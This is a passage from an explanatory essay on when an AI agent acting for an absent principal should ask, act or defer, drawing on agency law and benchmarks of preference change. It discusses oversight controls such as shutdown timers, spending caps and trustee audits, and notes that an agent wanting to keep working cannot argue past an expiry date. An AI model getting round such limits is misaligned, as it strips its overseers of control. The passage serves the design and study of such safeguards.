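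The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law by a private body of lawyers and judges, gives a standard for such explanations. It applies when an agent wants the principal's consent to something that would otherwise breach its duty of loyalty, such as dealing with her on behalf of an opposing party. The agent must disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she has indicated that she already knows it or doesn't want to know it. The test also suits the tenants' lawsuit, although no disloyalty is involved. The director should hear that the landlord is local and that the families may lose their homes, and she can skip whatever she already knows.

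Too many questions can make the answers worse. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, a post about its AI agents, reports that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. One of the company's products therefore offers to show the user a whole plan in advance. If the director has begun to say yes to everything, another question about the freezer costs her 15, and the agent learns nothing from her answer about whether her preferences have changed.

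### When nobody can be reached

Without the shop's telephone, the agent has to choose among actions, giving weight to how easily the director could undo each one. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, says that when a user's goals are unclear, an AI agent should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should prefer steps that it can easily reverse itself to steps that the user would have to reverse.

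Suppose the tenants' court hearing is six months away. Paying the £1,500 now has a 60% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 60, while a final refusal has an expected loss of 40. Telling the tenants that the director will decide when she returns might cause a loss of 10 through delay, so the agent should hold the request.

If the hearing is in week 4, holding the request has the same effect as refusing it, and costs 40. A smaller step may be better. The agent could pay a solicitor £200 to ask the court for a later date. If the director would have refused the case, she loses £200 and the charity has become slightly involved, at a cost of perhaps 15. If she would have supported it, the tenants are still in court but have lost time, at a cost of perhaps 20. The expected cost is

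0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17.

The agent would need authority to spend money this way, which the director could grant before she leaves.

Inaction can therefore do as much harm as a wrong payment. Anthropic makes a similar point in the constitution for its AI model, Claude, telling it never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A food bank that waits twelve weeks for a freezer may lose its stock. The agent is 95% sure of the director's answer in that case, so holding back the money would protect her from very little.

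Reversibility matters even when the telephone works. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that compares asking with acting both when its action is final and when the user can correct it. When correction is easy, acting straight away may be best. If the director could correct a mistaken refusal of the lawsuit with a total loss of 30, a 40% chance of error would mean an expected loss of 12, and the agent should refuse provisionally instead of sending someone on a two-hour walk. This only works if she reviews the decision later, so the agent has to keep a list of its provisional decisions for her return.

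### What the law says about old authority

Courts have long had to decide whether a human agent could still rely on instructions from a principal who had since fallen silent. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has communicated, that she wants it to act that way. This is close to the target f_t(x), her answer at the time of the decision, except that the agent's belief must be reasonable but need not be correct.

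Under section 3.09, authority ends when the agent and principal have agreed that it should, or when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". These could be a change in the world, such as a collapse in the charity's income, or news that the director has turned against freezers. Elapsed time isn't on the list, though the parties can agree on an end date and a statute can impose one. The chance of refusal needed to end authority is also much higher than 15%. An agent with a 20% chance of being wrong about freezers has no reason to conclude that the director would refuse, so its authority probably continues, though it would still be wise to telephone.

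In an older line of American cases, an agency with no fixed end date ended after a reasonable time, according to US Legal Forms' *Duration and Termination of Agency*. It quotes a 1969 Connecticut decision, *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings*, whose factors for judging what is reasonable include the nature of the act, the formality of the authorisation and "the likelihood of changes in the purposes of the principal". Time here is a proxy for changed preferences, so the limit is shorter for a principal whose purposes are more likely to change. The summary gives a separate test for new circumstances. Changed business conditions may end or suspend the agent's authority, however recent the instructions, if the agent should infer that the principal would not consent if she knew of them.

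In *Kip v. Howes*, a New York case of 1869, time matters because news takes time to reach the principal, not because the principal's wishes fade. The reasoning starts from a presumption about human nature, that a principal will not continue an authority that new circumstances have made useless. But someone who knows of those circumstances may assume that the agency continues until the principal has had a reasonable time to hear of them.

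The passage of time matters least to a durable power of attorney, which lets someone act for a person even after that person has lost the capacity to decide. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5-502* provides that such a power remains exercisable however long ago it was signed, unless the document states when it ends. An expiry rule would defeat the purpose, because a person who has lost capacity cannot sign a renewal. But an agent with authority to act may not know what the person would want. For example, a daughter with a ten-year-old power of attorney may have full authority to sell her father's house and very little idea whether he would agree.

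### Time limits as a safeguard

Elapsed time is a poor estimate of error, but it can still be a good limit on an agent's authority. The agent estimates novelty and change from its record and its descriptions, so it may not ask about a food bank whose new charges it failed to record, or about freezers if the director has come to oppose them without saying so. An expiry date requires no judgement from the agent and stops both mistakes without anyone having to detect them. A trustee can also check a date more easily than a density ratio, and an agent that wants to keep working can't argue its way past the date.

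The time limit caps the damage from wrong decisions. For a charity that gets about four requests a week, three weeks could bring at most 12 wrong decisions, costing 1,200, compared with 48, costing 4,800, in twelve weeks. The cap holds whatever causes the errors, but only while requests arrive at their usual rate. If a newspaper article tripled the number of requests, three weeks could bring 36 errors. A ceiling on total spending, or on the number of decisions without a precedent, would limit the damage even then.

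A time limit also stops the agent from doing work it does well. If the agent's authority expired after three weeks and nobody could renew it, the food bank would needlessly go without its freezer. The director can avoid this by naming a trustee who may extend the authority. She should also make sure that applicants know when it ends. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the end of an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent is still authorized. A promise the agent made in week 4 might therefore still bind the charity.

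The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires a limit of this kind. Before an AI agent takes on a long task, it and the user must agree on what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Every such agreement must include a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new agreement. The *Model Spec* suggests recording the terms in a form that software can enforce, with fields for the latest time and the maximum cost. It sets no standard length for the timer. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant proposes to finish all the bookings within 24 hours and spend no more than $4,000.

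Elsewhere the same document treats time as one piece of evidence among several. When an assistant can't tell whether an earlier instruction still applies, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context is still relevant where that is plausible, and consider common-sense cues, including the time between messages. The timer, by contrast, applies regardless of these cues. OpenAI also states that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on skills such as respecting the limits of their authority and "tracking intent over time".

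In Anthropic's post on trustworthy agents, check-ins depend on the task, and the post gives no time limit. It separates gaps that an agent can fill by its own research from questions of preference that only the user can settle, and describes training Claude to pause in ambiguous situations. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. But a complex task may be one the user has set many times before, and the figures don't show whether the extra questions came when Claude would otherwise have gone wrong. Anthropic's constitution also lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the things that make Claude less useful.

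Check-ins of this kind depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure. A timer is needed for when it doesn't, so the charity could use both. The agent would telephone about the lawsuit in week 1 and approve the freezer without a call. A trustee would review the agent's authority every few weeks, even if it had reported no doubts. At each review, the trustee could pick a few of the decisions the agent was surest of and check the original letters for anything the agent's descriptions had left out.

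## Testing whether a system keeps the two apart

Before the director leaves an agent in charge, she could test whether it distinguishes a change in her preferences from a gap in her record. The test needs four conditions, pairing a familiar or novel request with preferences that have or haven't changed. The time since she left must also vary independently of both factors, because otherwise an agent that considers only how long she has been gone might pass.

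### Building the four conditions

To compare familiar and novel cases, the tester should keep the request the same and change the record. One agent's record contains a dozen decisions on lawsuits, the other's contains none, and both agents receive the tenants' request. If the tester instead compared a request about a freezer with one about a lawsuit, the agent might do worse on the lawsuit only because lawsuits are harder to judge.

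To change the principal's preferences on demand, the tester in practice needs a simulated director who answers by a known rule. The tester could instead ask real people the same questions twelve weeks apart and sort the questions by whether the answers differed, but noise would make the sorting unreliable. With the earlier figures of 12% noise and 17% true reversals, only 60% of the differing answers would reflect a real change.

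The agent also needs some news of the director, because without it no system could tell the changed condition from the unchanged one. Suppose each case includes a message from a colleague who saw her that morning. In the unchanged condition, the colleague reports that the director has reread her old decisions and stands by them. In the changed condition, she has had a bereavement, after which 31% of her answers reverse. Because the message is fresh, it no longer matters how many weeks ago she left, and the tester can set that number to 1 or 12 by changing only the dates.

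By the earlier formula for repeated questions, an error rate of e then becomes e + 0.31(1 − 2e). With the usual rates of 5% on familiar requests and 40% on novel ones, and a 15% threshold for asking, a sound agent should behave as follows in both weeks:

| | Principal unchanged | Principal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar request | 5% chance of error: act | 33%: repeat an old question |
| Novel request | 40%: ask about the new request | 46%: ask about the new request, and check an old answer if other decisions depend on it |

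The time-only rule from the earlier example gives 8.5% in week 1 and 26% in week 12, whatever the condition. It therefore acts on everything in week 1 and asks about everything in week 12. With 100 cases per condition in each week, it takes 124 wrong actions in week 1, 119 of them in the three conditions where it should have asked. In week 12 it asks 100 needless questions. With the earlier penalties of 100 for an error and 15 for a question, its total penalty is 18,400, compared with 10,000 for the sound agent.

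A second version of the test leaves out the colleague's message and lets the director's preferences change at her measured rate. Elapsed time is now evidence that they may have changed, so an agent that ignored it would be too confident. The chance of error should rise from about 6% in week 1 to 20% in week 12 on familiar requests, but only from 40% to 43% on novel ones. A sound agent's confidence should therefore fall over time mainly on familiar requests.

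### Scoring the answers and the questions

The tester should compare the agent's stated chance of error with its actual error rate separately for each condition. The table shows an agent that recognises novel requests but ignores all news of the director.

| | Actual chance of error | Stated chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, unchanged | 5% | 19% |
| Familiar, changed | 33% | 19% |
| Novel, unchanged | 40% | 43% |
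| Novel, changed | 46% | 43% |
| All four | 31% | 31% |

The agent's average is exactly right, but it is off by 14 points in both familiar conditions, in opposite directions. The consequences depend on the penalty for asking a question. At a penalty of 15, the agent asks about everything, including 100 requests it could have handled alone. At 25, it acts on all the familiar requests and gets 33 of the 100 wrong where the director has changed. A test at a single penalty would reveal only one of these failures.

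In the version without news, the tester should combine the changed and unchanged cases before checking calibration, because an agent that can't know which director it is serving should give the same figure for both.

A test has to count both needless questions and wrong actions, since an agent can avoid all wrong actions by always asking, or all needless questions by never asking. A question is needless only if the chance of error was too low to justify it, whether or not the agent's guess turned out to be right. When the director is unchanged, the agent would guess correctly on 60 of the 100 novel requests, but all 100 questions are worth asking.

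The agent can also ask at the right moment but choose the wrong question. The tester can score a question by dividing the doubt it removes by the doubt the best available question would have removed. In the earlier telephone example, asking about the lawsuit in week 1 reduced the variance for the lawsuit by 0.684, and repeating the freezer question reduced it by 0.011. An agent that repeated the freezer question would score 2%, although it would get full marks if the tester only counted questions.

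With 100 cases per condition, an error rate of 33% has a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to show the problem with the agent in the table, but the tester would need more than 500 cases per condition to distinguish 40% from 46% reliably.

### Noticing that the user has changed

Much of the recent work on AI assistants tests only for changes in the principal. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether assistants notice that a remembered fact about a user no longer holds. In its example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The assistant has to infer that the cycling has stopped. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of language models, had experts check them, and hid each pair of remarks in long records of unrelated conversation.

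Each scenario comes with three prompts. In the cycling scenario, the first is a question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a bike maintenance plan, which assumes that the user does. The third is just a request for a commuting plan for the week. In some scenarios, the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, such as where the user lives. In others, as with the broken leg, it affects the old fact indirectly. The table gives the share of correct responses for the best existing model and for a prototype the researchers built.

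| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect | Prototype, same fact | Prototype, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually identified the old fact as out of date when asked about it directly, but relied on that fact when a request assumed it was still true. When a new remark arrives, the prototype checks which memories are still valid, before anyone makes a request. This raised the overall score of a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%, compared with 55.2% for Gemini. The prototype still did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which most resemble the post at the charity. Newer models may do better.

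Every scenario contains a change, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a system for being too ready to believe that its users have changed. The cyclist's preferences may also be the same as before. If the assistant counts the broken leg as part of the situation, the commuting request arises in new circumstances, and the user may like cycling as much as ever. The benchmark therefore tests whether an assistant connects a new fact to a later request, which it needs to do whether the user's preferences or circumstances have changed.

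A fairer comparison pairs each changed case with an unchanged one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) does this for eight language models. When the user's intent changed, their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.19 to 0.30 lower on easy cases and 0.34 to 0.45 lower on hard ones.

### Forgetting when only some users change

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, put changed and unchanged users in the same experiment. They used a dataset in which 1,500 people had rated responses from 21 language models. They trained a small program to predict the ratings, then inverted some people's ratings, so that those people's favourite responses became their least liked. The program kept choosing responses and learning from the resulting ratings.

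Their method keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a prediction's error is larger than that average, the method lowers its confidence in predictions for similar combinations of user and response, but not for the rest. With half the users inverted, its responses received an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that kept learning and always chose the response with the highest predicted rating averaged 0.601. The best program that discarded data by age averaged 0.560, barely more than the 0.542 from choosing at random. When nobody changed, the new method averaged 0.681 and the program that always chose the highest prediction averaged 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

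These averages conceal a possible cost. The paper describes performance for users who had not changed as similar under the two programs. But it also reports average regret, the gap to the best available response, and there the two groups differ:

| | Ratings inverted | Ratings unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.227 | 0.240 |
| Always choose the highest prediction | 0.355 | 0.190 |

By these figures, the method helped the changed users a great deal and somewhat hurt the others. Its predictions were well calibrated overall, with an average gap of about 0.01 between predicted and actual ratings, but this average combines both groups, so opposite errors could cancel out.

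After one pass through the data with half the users inverted, the method's lead was only 0.004, which could be chance. The lead of 0.040 came after ten passes over the same interactions. The method had ratings to learn from in each pass, whereas the charity's agent gets none while the director is away. The method is meant for people who change in some respects and not others, but the experiment inverted all of an affected person's ratings. Like the earlier experiments with non-stationary DPO, it changed preferences without deliberately making the situations new.

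### Applying old preferences to new situations

*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests the opposite condition, in which the user is the same and the situation is new. Its questions are about preferences that the user never stated but that follow from ones they did. Language models did worse on these questions than on questions about stated preferences. But when reminded to consider the user's preferences, several models did better on the new questions than they had on the stated-preference questions without a reminder. Part of the drop therefore came from models failing to use the preferences they had been given, rather than from the new situation.

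The opposite mistake is to apply the record to unrelated decisions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives assistants memories of a user's lifestyle and personality, then sets them professional tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. The researchers selected its 105 scenarios as worst cases, in which the memories tend to distort the settings the assistant chooses for its tools. The results therefore show that the mistake can happen, but not how common it is. At the charity, an agent would make the same mistake if it approved a lawsuit because the director is generous with freezers.

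### Recording where a preference applies and whether it still holds

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of mistake with one system. A language model reads the user's history and current request and writes short records for a second model, the agent, which has to respond. Each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The scope is where the claim applies, such as "this delivery only". The status is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user told the assistant to stop using the claim.

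To check whether these labels work, the researchers wrote 90 short multiple-choice tests, covering ten topics under nine conditions. Within each topic, the question and answers stay the same and one detail varies, as in the design recommended above. The table shows how many of the ten tests per condition each of two agents answered correctly, for five of the nine conditions.

| | Qwen agent | DeepSeek agent |
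|---|---|---|
| Preference still active | 10 | 10 |
| Preference superseded | 9 | 9 |
| Preference applies only with partner; partner present | 10 | 10 |
| Preference applies only with partner; user alone | 10 | 2 |
| Preference retracted | 1 | 2 |

Both agents handled a changed preference well, but DeepSeek usually applied a conditional preference outside its scope, even though all ten records stated the condition correctly. All ten records of retracted preferences were also correct, yet both agents mostly kept using those preferences. A retraction is not quite a change of preference, since someone who asks an assistant to forget her taste in architecture may still have it. But the result shows that an agent can disregard a correct record.

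With ten tests per condition, a score of nine is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. On a larger benchmark of 5,000 questions, leaving out the evidence, scope and status labels reduced accuracy by only 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points. The labels may matter more in the rare cases where a preference has changed or doesn't apply, but those cases would have little effect on an overall average.

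The system also can't pass the calibration part of the four-condition test as it stands because, as Lu and colleagues explain, the records express confidence in words, not probabilities. The short tests make the agent choose an answer, so they don't show whether it would have known to ask.

### When situations and judges change together

Reward models have a similar problem with data unlike their training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from people's judgements and then labels examples for a larger one. The method is meant to show how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained models on one set of judgements about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other sets.

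On new examples from the same dataset, a large model trained in the ordinary weak-to-strong way came within 1.0 percentage point, on average, of one trained on correct labels. On other datasets it fell 6.4 points short of the best comparison model. The small model's labelling mistakes caused 1.2 points of that loss. The other 5.2 came from the move between datasets, since they would have remained even with correct labels from the original dataset.

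That move changes the situations and the judges at once, going straight from familiar and unchanged to novel and changed in the grid. Le and colleagues say that the datasets may differ in their prompts, response styles, annotator instructions and standards of judgement, and that their experiments do not separate the effects of these differences. The 5.2 points could come from unfamiliar prompts, judges with different standards, or both.

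New labels could separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the judges. If the people who judged one dataset also judged a sample from another, a tester could change either the prompts or the judges while keeping the other fixed. Even then, a difference between two groups of people would only be a proxy for a change in one person.

The researchers propose a technique that keeps the large model's internal representations close to their original state. It reduced the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The reduction came mostly from the part due to bad labels, and the 5.2 points did not change.

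### The missing condition

The table shows which conditions the four main studies cover.

| | Familiar, unchanged | Familiar, changed | Novel, unchanged | Novel, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | No | Yes, unless the new fact counts as part of the situation | Only if it does | No |
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
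| Le and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the causes mixed |

None of the four covers all the conditions, and none scores whether a system chose the question that would resolve its doubt. Their main results also don't compare short and long absences with everything else held fixed.

*CAPTURE* (2026) comes closer. Its 2,400 simulated episodes include users whose preferences change suddenly, gradually or back and forth. They also include users with two lasting preferences, each for a different area of life, which a system could mistake for a change of mind. The time between events varies from five minutes to 14 days. But each episode belongs to one type, so none combines a change of preference with preferences that differ by area. Other benchmarks may combine the two, since new ones appear almost every month.

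The missing combination matters because a system can handle each factor alone and still fail when they occur together. After news of a bereavement, an agent might sensibly ask the director the freezer question again. If the director gives the same answer, the agent might wrongly conclude that its guess about the lawsuit is also reliable.

The short tests by Lu and colleagues could be extended to detect this. Suppose a user likes spicy food when eating out with a partner, later loses the taste for it, and now wants lunch alone. Four versions of this history would cover the four conditions, and dating each version both a week ago and three months ago would vary the elapsed time separately. Ten topics would give 80 cases. The agent would also need to be able to ask the user either about meals with the partner or about meals alone.
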